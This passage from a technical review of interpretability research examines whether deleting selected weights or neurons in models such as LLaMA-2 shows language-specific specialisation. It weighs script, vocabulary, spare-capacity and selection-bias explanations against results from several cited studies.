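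In such a test, the other 97% to 99% of the connections still supply activations from a very similar sentence, which differs only in the detail that matters. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that a circuit needed more components to keep performing well when zeros were used instead of average activations. The apparent size of a sufficient circuit therefore depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the rest.

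A circuit can also pass the test and still be incomplete. Gong and colleagues deleted the three main name heads from the full GPT-2 model and from a circuit without the backup heads, then compared how much each lost. The two losses differed by 0.47. Adding the eight heads their method ranked highest to the circuit cut the difference to 0.24, while adding eight random heads gave a difference of 0.50.

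For single weights, keeping only the selected set is not a useful test, because setting the other 99% of a model's weights to zero would leave no working network, whichever 1% remained. Copying the set into a model that lacks the ability is more practical. Sun and colleagues tried this with pairs of models, one from before training to follow instructions and one from after. One task was to answer in capital letters. They ranked components by how much of the trained model's behaviour returned when they copied over each component's activations, and separately by how much returned when they copied over its weights.

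Deleting a few of the top attention heads from the first ranking sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone brought little of it back. Deleting the top early-layer neurons from the second ranking did severe damage, and restoring them recovered much of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mainly pass on a signal that originates in the neurons' weights. Deletion alone would have made both groups look essential without showing where the signal originates.

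Zhang and colleagues did not run a sufficiency test on the shared region or the sets for single languages. They could have taken a model with poor Russian, trained a copy of it until its Russian was good, and then transferred only the copy's high-scoring Russian weights back to the original. If this lowered the original's loss on Russian much more than transferring an equal number of randomly chosen weights from the same matrices, that would be evidence that the selected weights carry part of what the training added.

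## Whether damage confined to one language shows specialised weights

Deleting the Russian set from the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 raised the loss on Russian by 1.23 nats and on Spanish by only 0.05. Real, selective damage like this has at least three possible causes besides weights specialised for Russian, and a researcher can test for each of them. These alternatives matter because the argument's third premise is that such a gap is evidence of specialisation.

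| Other explanation | Control | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The weights handle a script or a vocabulary | One language in two scripts | The damage follows the script |
| The language has fewer spare weights | Languages with equal baseline performance | The difference in damage shrinks |
| The selection produced the difference | The same procedure on two random halves of one language | The halves differ about as much as two languages do |

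### Script and vocabulary

Damage from the Russian set spread to Ukrainian, and damage from the Arabic set spread to Persian, so these weights may handle Cyrillic or Arabic letters and have little to do with grammar.

Other entries in the same results show that script can't be the whole explanation. Spanish and Vietnamese both use Latin letters, yet deleting the Spanish set raised the loss on Vietnamese by only 0.05 nats, compared with 0.60 on Italian. Vocabulary could explain that gap, because Spanish and Italian have many similar words. Korean and Japanese use different scripts but have similar sentence structure, and deleting the Korean set raised the loss on Japanese by 0.32 nats, compared with 0.07 on Chinese. This is weak evidence that some of the weights relate to grammar.

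A deletion can also raise the loss on Russian text by shifting probability to tokens in other scripts. A rise of 1.23 nats means that the correct token typically gets 29% of the probability it had before. The loss would rise by this much if the model moved 71% of its probability to other scripts and kept the relative probabilities of Russian tokens the same. A researcher could check for this by recomputing the loss over Cyrillic tokens alone, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one.

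Some attention heads affect which script a model writes in. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, ran Llama-3.1-8B on 50 pairs of prompts, each with the same Hindi sentence in Devanagari and in Latin letters. They copied the last-token activation of one head at a time from the Devanagari run into the Latin run and measured how far the prediction moved toward Devanagari. Only a few heads in later layers had a large effect. Copying five of them throughout generation made the model write Devanagari on every test prompt, while copying five random heads did not.

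Heads found with Hindi and Arabic also changed the output script in most of the five other languages tested, which included Russian, Greek and Japanese. A search that compared Hindi only with Spanish and French could therefore mislabel these heads as specific to Hindi. In the opposite direction, from Devanagari to Latin script, Gurgurov and colleagues found only small effects spread over many heads. Deleting a few heads could thus damage languages in other scripts more than those in Latin script, even if no head is specific to one language.

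Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, ran the transliteration test on neurons. They used software to rewrite sentences in Latin letters, then ran LAPE, which selects neurons by how often they are active in each language, on the original and romanised versions. They compared the two selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. In Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity was typically below 0.3, and the romanised versions shared almost no selected neurons with English. Larger models that could translate much of the romanised text gave the same result, so poor comprehension is not the main reason for the low overlap.

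Shuffling the words in each sentence destroys most of the grammar, but it had much less effect on which neurons were selected. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese and Thai, the sets of neurons selected for normal and shuffled text often had a similarity above 0.7. Deleting the neurons selected for both normal and shuffled Hindi raised the loss by 1.03 nats, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. Deleting those selected only for normal Hindi raised it by 0.08. LAPE's Hindi neurons therefore seem to depend more on words and letters than on sentence structure.

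In another intervention, Verma and colleagues took the neurons selected only for Hindi in Devanagari and replaced their activations with averages from English text. Perplexity rose to 7.74 times its original value in an 8-billion-weight Llama model but fell to 0.31 times in the 1-billion-weight one. They attribute the fall to the smaller model switching to English. But a model that has switched to English should predict a fixed Hindi text worse, so the fall can't show that the neurons are unimportant for Hindi.

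Serbian offers a cleaner comparison because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and software can convert one to the other without loss. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) compared sentences in the two scripts in five Gemma models. It used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The same sentence in the two scripts activated feature sets with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts. Similarity for the same sentence rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

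The Hindi and Serbian results are compatible, because LAPE keeps only the most selective neurons, whereas Karne compared all the features active at the last token. A model could read and write letters with a few script-specific neurons and process the content with shared ones. Serbian is also a favourable case for finding shared features, because a model has probably seen far more Serbian in both scripts than Hindi romanised by software. But Karne used only 30 groups of sentences and did not delete anything, so the Serbian results do not show that the shared features matter for predicting Serbian.

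Neither study used the first-order score. A researcher could test premise 3 directly by scoring weights on Serbian in Cyrillic, deleting the selected weights, and measuring the loss on Serbian in both scripts and on Russian. Damage to Serbian in both scripts but not to Russian would support specialisation for the language, while damage only to Russian and Cyrillic Serbian would suggest specialisation for the script.

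A narrower task would also help, because perplexity mixes spelling, vocabulary and grammar. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used English subject-verb agreement. They ranked neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with RelP, the modified gradient method, and found that about 200, counting a neuron separately at each token position, were enough to control the choice of verb. The model kept nearly all its preference for the correct verb when they set every other neuron to its average activation, and lost nearly all of it when they did the same to the selected neurons. The same test in Russian would show whether a Russian set contains weights needed for agreement.

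### Languages with fewer spare weights

Removing a weight used for many languages can harm only one of them if the model has backup weights for the others. The weight then looks specific to that language. In a model trained mostly on English, such backups are probably missing more often for Vietnamese than for English.

Results from Le and Li fit this explanation. They deleted a set of neurons selected for English from LLaMA-2. All three of their multiple-choice tests have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

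| Test | Intact | English set deleted | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (MMLU) | 45.8% | 34.8% | 53% |
| Vietnamese (Belebele) | 37.2% | 28.1% | 75% |
| Chinese (C-Eval) | 34.7% | 28.0% | 69% |

English lost the most percentage points but the smallest share of its above-chance accuracy. Deleting the same neurons from the chat version of the model lowered its scores for open-ended answers, on a ten-point scale, by 2.0 in English, 2.4 in Chinese and 3.8 in Vietnamese. By the last two measures, the English set is more important for Vietnamese than for English.

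A general lack of spare weights can't explain the whole damage matrix for LLaMA-2, because deleting any set would then harm a fragile language. But deleting the Spanish set did little harm to Russian, and vice versa.

The explanation could still account for this if one general weight lacked a spare only in Russian and another lacked one only in Spanish. Ruling this out would require deleting the spares as well.

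The control requires languages with equal baseline performance, and equal shares of training text do not guarantee this. A researcher could compare two languages on tasks that the intact model does equally well in both, or train a small model on equal amounts of similar text in each.

Low baseline performance can also distort the selection. In *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn that when a model understands a text poorly, the active neurons may be ones that respond to unfamiliar or noisy input. For one part of their study, they therefore used only word pairs that the model could already translate, 100 for each pair of languages. This makes the selection more reliable, but a deletion can still damage some languages more easily than others.

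### Differences produced by the selection

Selecting weights that score high on one language and low on the others is likely to produce a difference between languages even if the weights are not specialised. Suppose that deleting any weight does 1 unit of harm on each half of a Russian text, A and B, but the scores contain normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. A researcher selects the weights that score above 2 on A and below 2 on B. Their scores on that text average 2.5 on A and 0.7 on B, so they look more than three times as important for A. On new text, both averages return to 1.

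Measuring damage on new text removes this error, but the procedure can still select weights because of real differences between the samples that have nothing to do with language. If the Russian sample consists of novels and the Spanish sample of news, it will also select weights that matter more for novels. It can also miss differences between languages, for example when training makes the absolute-mean scores rank the weights in the same order for both.

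The control adds a deletion test to the comparison of two Russian samples. The researcher treats two random halves of the Russian text as if they were two languages, deletes the weights that remain for each half after subtraction, and measures the loss on new text like each half. Any gap between the damage to the matching half (the diagonal of the damage matrix) and the damage to the other half shows how large a difference the procedure can produce without a difference in language. Splitting the text by source instead, with novels in one half and news in the other, would show the effect of the type of text.

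None of the studies of language-specific sets ran this control. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to explain the LLaMA-2 results, because it would not make damage from the Russian set spread to Ukrainian but not to Spanish. Differences between the texts are harder to rule out.

### CRANE, LAPE and random neurons

Other ways of choosing units can show whether selective damage depends on the first-order score. Le and Li's method, CRANE, works backward through the model, dividing its output among the neurons so that the total stays the same at every layer. Each neuron's share is its relevance for that input. Kurtosis measures how much a distribution depends on rare extreme values, and CRANE selects neurons whose relevance has high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

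High kurtosis is an odd sign of importance. A neuron whose relevance is 1 on one sentence in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of about 98. A neuron that contributes a large, nearly constant amount to every Russian sentence can have a very low kurtosis, so CRANE could miss it.

Le and Li deleted the selected neurons in LLaMA-2 and compared the results with those of deleting LAPE's neurons and equal numbers of random neurons. The table gives LangSpec-F1, which combines how much the deletion harms the target language with how little it harms the others.

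| Target language | CRANE, multiple choice | LAPE, multiple choice | Random, multiple choice | CRANE, open-ended | LAPE, open-ended | Random, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| Vietnamese | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Chinese | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

CRANE beat LAPE in all six comparisons. Le and Li also write that it scored consistently higher than random selection, but on the Chinese multiple-choice test it scored only about half as high as random selection. Deleting CRANE's Chinese set lowered accuracy on that test by 1.6 percentage points, while deleting random neurons lowered it by 3.1. Deleting the Chinese set hurt Vietnamese most, by 3.8 points.

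The Chinese result may be partly noise. The published accuracies are consistent with a test of 1,346 questions, which would give each accuracy a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the intact model scored less than ten points above chance. In Vietnamese, the score for open-ended answers also had little room to fall. Another language model graded these answers from 1 to 10, and the intact model averaged only 1.9.

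Which set looks specific also depends on the type of question. The Vietnamese set looks highly specific on multiple-choice questions but hardly at all on open-ended ones, while the Chinese set shows the opposite. In English, random neurons scored almost as high as CRANE's on the open-ended questions. These results support selective damage in some cases, but they are too inconsistent to show that CRANE finds neurons specialised for each language.

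LAPE does better in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the activations of the neurons LAPE identified with averages from other languages lowered accuracy on a reading test by 2.75 points in the target language and 0.07 points in the others. Le and Li used a different model and set the neurons to zero, so the two studies may not conflict.

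The distribution-aware method also uses negative activations, which LAPE treats as inactive. Disabling the neurons it selected for a single language lowered accuracy in that language by 4.94 points and hardly affected the others. Averaged over seven languages, disabling its neurons raised the loss on the target language 4.9 times as much per neuron as disabling LAPE's. The difference was clearest for English, where disabling LAPE's neurons did not measurably raise the loss, while disabling the distribution-aware method's neurons raised it by 1.47 nats.

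The damage could also be large because the selected neurons are moved a long way. The method chooses neurons whose activations differ between languages and then replaces each activation with the average for the other languages, which tends to be a large change. But the size of the change does not explain the damage, because when the researchers moved random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations, the loss on the target language rose by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

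English, French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian all use Latin letters, yet in the same study, disabling the single-language neurons for each raised the loss on that language by 0.6 nats or more and barely affected the others. Differences in script alone can't explain why the damage was confined to one language, although differences in vocabulary could.

### Languages, code and academic subjects

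Finding neurons selective for a language would mean little if selective neurons appeared for every way of dividing text. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether they do by applying the same procedure to two sets of categories. The first set was English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. The second was four academic subject areas, all in English: quantitative subjects, biomedicine, the humanities and social sciences, and elementary science.

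They measured the average size of each neuron's activation in each category and calculated the category's share of the total. They excluded the most active 0.1% of neurons, which limits the influence of outliers. For each category, they then selected the 2% of neurons with the highest share, set them to zero, and measured the rise in loss. From this they subtracted the rise caused by zeroing an equal number of random neurons. The table gives the difference for the languages and code, in nats.

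| Model | Average on the set's own category | Average on the other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.82 | −0.012 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.19 | −0.060 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 0.006 |

These matrices are far more diagonal than LLaMA-2's. The largest entry was for Chinese in Mistral-7B, where deleting the Chinese set raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.013 on English. The procedure selects neurons by activation size, so they may differ from those with high first-order scores. But the result is strong evidence that models contain neurons that matter far more for one language or code than for the others.

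None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity in one academic subject, while 0.65% to 1.14% of neurons passed this threshold for a language or code. A simple classifier could still identify the subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy, so a model can carry information about a category without having neurons devoted to it.

Armstrong and colleagues describe the damage matrices for subjects as flat, but the published figures cast doubt on this. Across the three models, average damage ranged from 0.121 to 0.181 in accuracy for a set's own subject and from 0.031 to 0.076 for the others. These ranges imply that the ratio of own-subject damage to other-subject damage was at least 3.9 in one model, although the paper gives 2.4 as the highest. Either ratio suggests a modest preference for the set's own subject. This result is hard to compare with the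 one for languages, because damage is measured in accuracy for subjects and in loss for languages.

The sets for different languages shared almost no neurons, with a highest Jaccard similarity of 0.003. This is poor evidence of specialisation, because the sets for different subjects were nearly as separate, with a highest similarity of 0.016. Ranking neurons by the share of their activity in each category keeps the sets apart, since a neuron with more than half its activity in one category can't have a high share in another.

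Damage that seems confined to one category can prove to be wider when a researcher adds a new test. Deleting the code neurons lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, written in English, by 16 to 24 percentage points more than deleting random neurons. Deleting the English neurons lowered it by 13.3 points in Llama but had little effect in the other two models. The test had only 150 problems, so small differences may be noise, but the effect of deleting the code neurons is too large and consistent to be noise. A researcher who tested only the original four categories would have concluded that the code neurons were specific to code.

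Armstrong and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training data. Chinese text and program code contain very different tokens from English prose, so training on them repeatedly adjusts a separate group of neurons. Biology and physics texts share most of their words and grammar, so training on them adjusts largely the same neurons. This explanation is plausible and fits the results, but they did not train any models to test it. They also claim that a set's effect on mathematics depends on how much Chinese mathematics was in the model's training data, but this claim relies on assumptions about the training mixtures.

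The same results would also fit a simpler explanation, that different tokens produce different activations however the training text was organised. Researchers could separate the effect of tokens from the effect of language by training a model on English documents, half of which use a second version of every token. Both halves would have the same grammar and subjects. If deletion still produced a diagonal damage matrix, different tokens would be enough to create selective neurons.

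### Tests with known answers

Nobody knows which weights in an ordinary language model serve Russian, so a method for finding them can't be checked against a known answer. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) created a known answer by training a new piece of information into a small, chosen subset of a model's weights. A method for locating information should then select those weights. In a second benchmark, they took a text that the model had memorised during ordinary training, deleted the neurons that a method selected for it, and measured how much of the text the model forgot.

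According to the summary of the results in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025), these methods can find neurons that contribute to memorisation, but removing them often affects other memorised texts too. Finding weights that matter for one text is thus easier than finding weights that matter only for that text, and the same is probably true for languages.

*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* continues this approach with small models into which the researchers planted random noise or hidden triggers. Most of the earlier removal methods they tested, including those from Chang and colleagues, traded speed against effectiveness. Balanced Subnet, the best of the new methods, did better on several measures. These experiments test how well a method removes unwanted text, but they do not show whether it has found every weight involved.

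A similar benchmark for languages would take a model trained without Korean, train only a chosen 1% of its weights on Korean, and check whether the first-order score identifies those weights. Success would show that the score can identify a small set of language-specific weights when one exists. It wouldn't show that ordinary training, which can change every weight, produces such a set.

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks to apply five arithmetic rules, such as a + b and a², to the same pair of seven-digit binary numbers. The networks were small enough for them to delete each weight in turn and measure how much each rule's output changed. They also computed a mean-square first-order score that used the output in place of the loss.

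For each rule, the top quarter of the weights in each matrix was selected by either measure, and all other weights were set to zero. Over 30 training runs, both measures gave subnetworks that kept much of the full network's accuracy on the chosen rule and did worse on the others. The measures could still have selected different weights, because this agreement is only in how the subnetworks behaved.

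The poor results on the other rules are weak evidence that the rules use different weights. Each rule has its own output numbers, and a weight leading to one rule's output has no effect on another's, so it scores zero for every other rule. Keeping only the weights for a + b therefore removes every final connection to the output for a². The subnetwork would fail on a² even if the two rules shared every weight in the earlier layers. Its success on the chosen rule is more informative, because the design did not guarantee it.

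Scores in the earlier layers avoid this problem. Shi and colleagues measured how concentrated each weight's score was on a single rule. In the deepest hidden block, the typical value was 0.28 after ordinary training and 0.88 after training with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Weights in the first block remained more widely shared. Because specialisation depended strongly on the training method, the result may not carry over to language models trained without such a penalty.

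### Localisation and editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that they could change how a model stored a fact by editing weights in a different place from the one that existing methods had identified. Finding where a model holds some information therefore doesn't necessarily show where to alter it.

The reverse inference, from a successful edit to localisation, is also weak unless the researcher has tried editing other locations. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* describes a method for finding the most effective edit at any chosen location, and gives a case in which edits seem to confirm a localisation that is wrong. The best edits at random locations could work just as well.

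*Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that it may be too rigid to assume that a few neurons store each fact. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains uncertain whether restricting changes to selected regions helps when removing knowledge, because earlier evaluations were not thorough enough.

Training the weights identified as Russian-specific may not be the best way to improve a model's Russian. In BLOOM, training the general neurons improved translation more than training the language-specific ones. The language-specific neurons could still be specialised, because a model can depend on some weights for an ability even if training others improves it more. But showing that training a set of weights improves a language doesn't by itself confirm that the set is specialised for it.

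### Conditional deletion of single weights

A stricter test is to describe when a weight matters, then check that description by deleting the weight only some of the time. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied this test to single weights. They first deleted a weight everywhere and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to about 100 candidate rules for recognising those tokens, such as "the current token is *import* or *from*".

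To test a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, then did the reverse. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model and L_del the loss with the weight deleted everywhere. If L_f is the loss with the weight restored only where rule f applies, the recovery is

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_{\text{del}} - L_0}.$$

The inverse uses the same formula with the weight restored only where the rule does not apply. A perfect rule has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. A weight passed if its best rule had a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. The rule also had to apply to at most half of the tokens, because a rule that applied to every token would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything about the weight.

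Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared two sparse transformers, trained so that about 98% or 99% of their weights were zero, with two ordinary dense ones. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. For the last column, a weight passed only if its average over ten further samples of text was reliably high.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
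| Sparse, program code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Comparing scores across repeated samples of text is similar to the control that splits one language into two halves. In Pythia-70m, only 47% of the variation in scores between weights reflected stable differences, and the rest came from the choice of text. In the sparse models, the figure was about 85% to 90%. A study that used one sample of text to select weights in an ordinary model could therefore report many weights as specialised that would not seem so on another sample.

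The low rates for dense models don't rule out language-specific weights. The rules mainly described the current token and its neighbours, and the researchers did not test rules such as "the text is Russian". Many weights in dense models also had effects almost too small to measure. But the results suggest that a single weight in a dense model rarely has one short, reliable description.

The test adapts easily to languages. Suppose a collection of separate passages contains equal amounts of text in several languages, and the rule is "the text is Russian". Restoring the weight on Russian passages removes the damage to Russian and leaves the damage to the other languages, so

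$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{Russian}}}{\sum_c \Delta_c},$$

where Δ_c is the deletion effect on language c. The inverse is then 1 minus the recovery. A weight passes if Russian suffers at least 75% of the total damage.

The same calculation works for a set of weights. For the Russian set in LLaMA-2, the damage to the six languages used in the selection totals 1.44 nats, with 1.23 of that in Russian. The recovery is 0.85, so the rule "the text is Russian" passes. Including Ukrainian, which has 0.88 nats of damage, raises the total to 2.32 and lowers the recovery to 0.53, so the rule fails. The rule "the text is in Cyrillic" has a recovery of 0.91 on the same seven languages, so it passes.

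The rule "the text is in an East Slavic language" fits as well as "the text is in Cyrillic", because both pick out the same two languages. Testing on Bulgarian, a South Slavic language written in Cyrillic, and on Russian written in Latin letters would help separate script from ancestry. A set of weights can also pass when few of its weights would pass alone, for example if a small number of them cause most of the damage. Testing a sample of the weights one at a time would show how many fit the description of the whole set.
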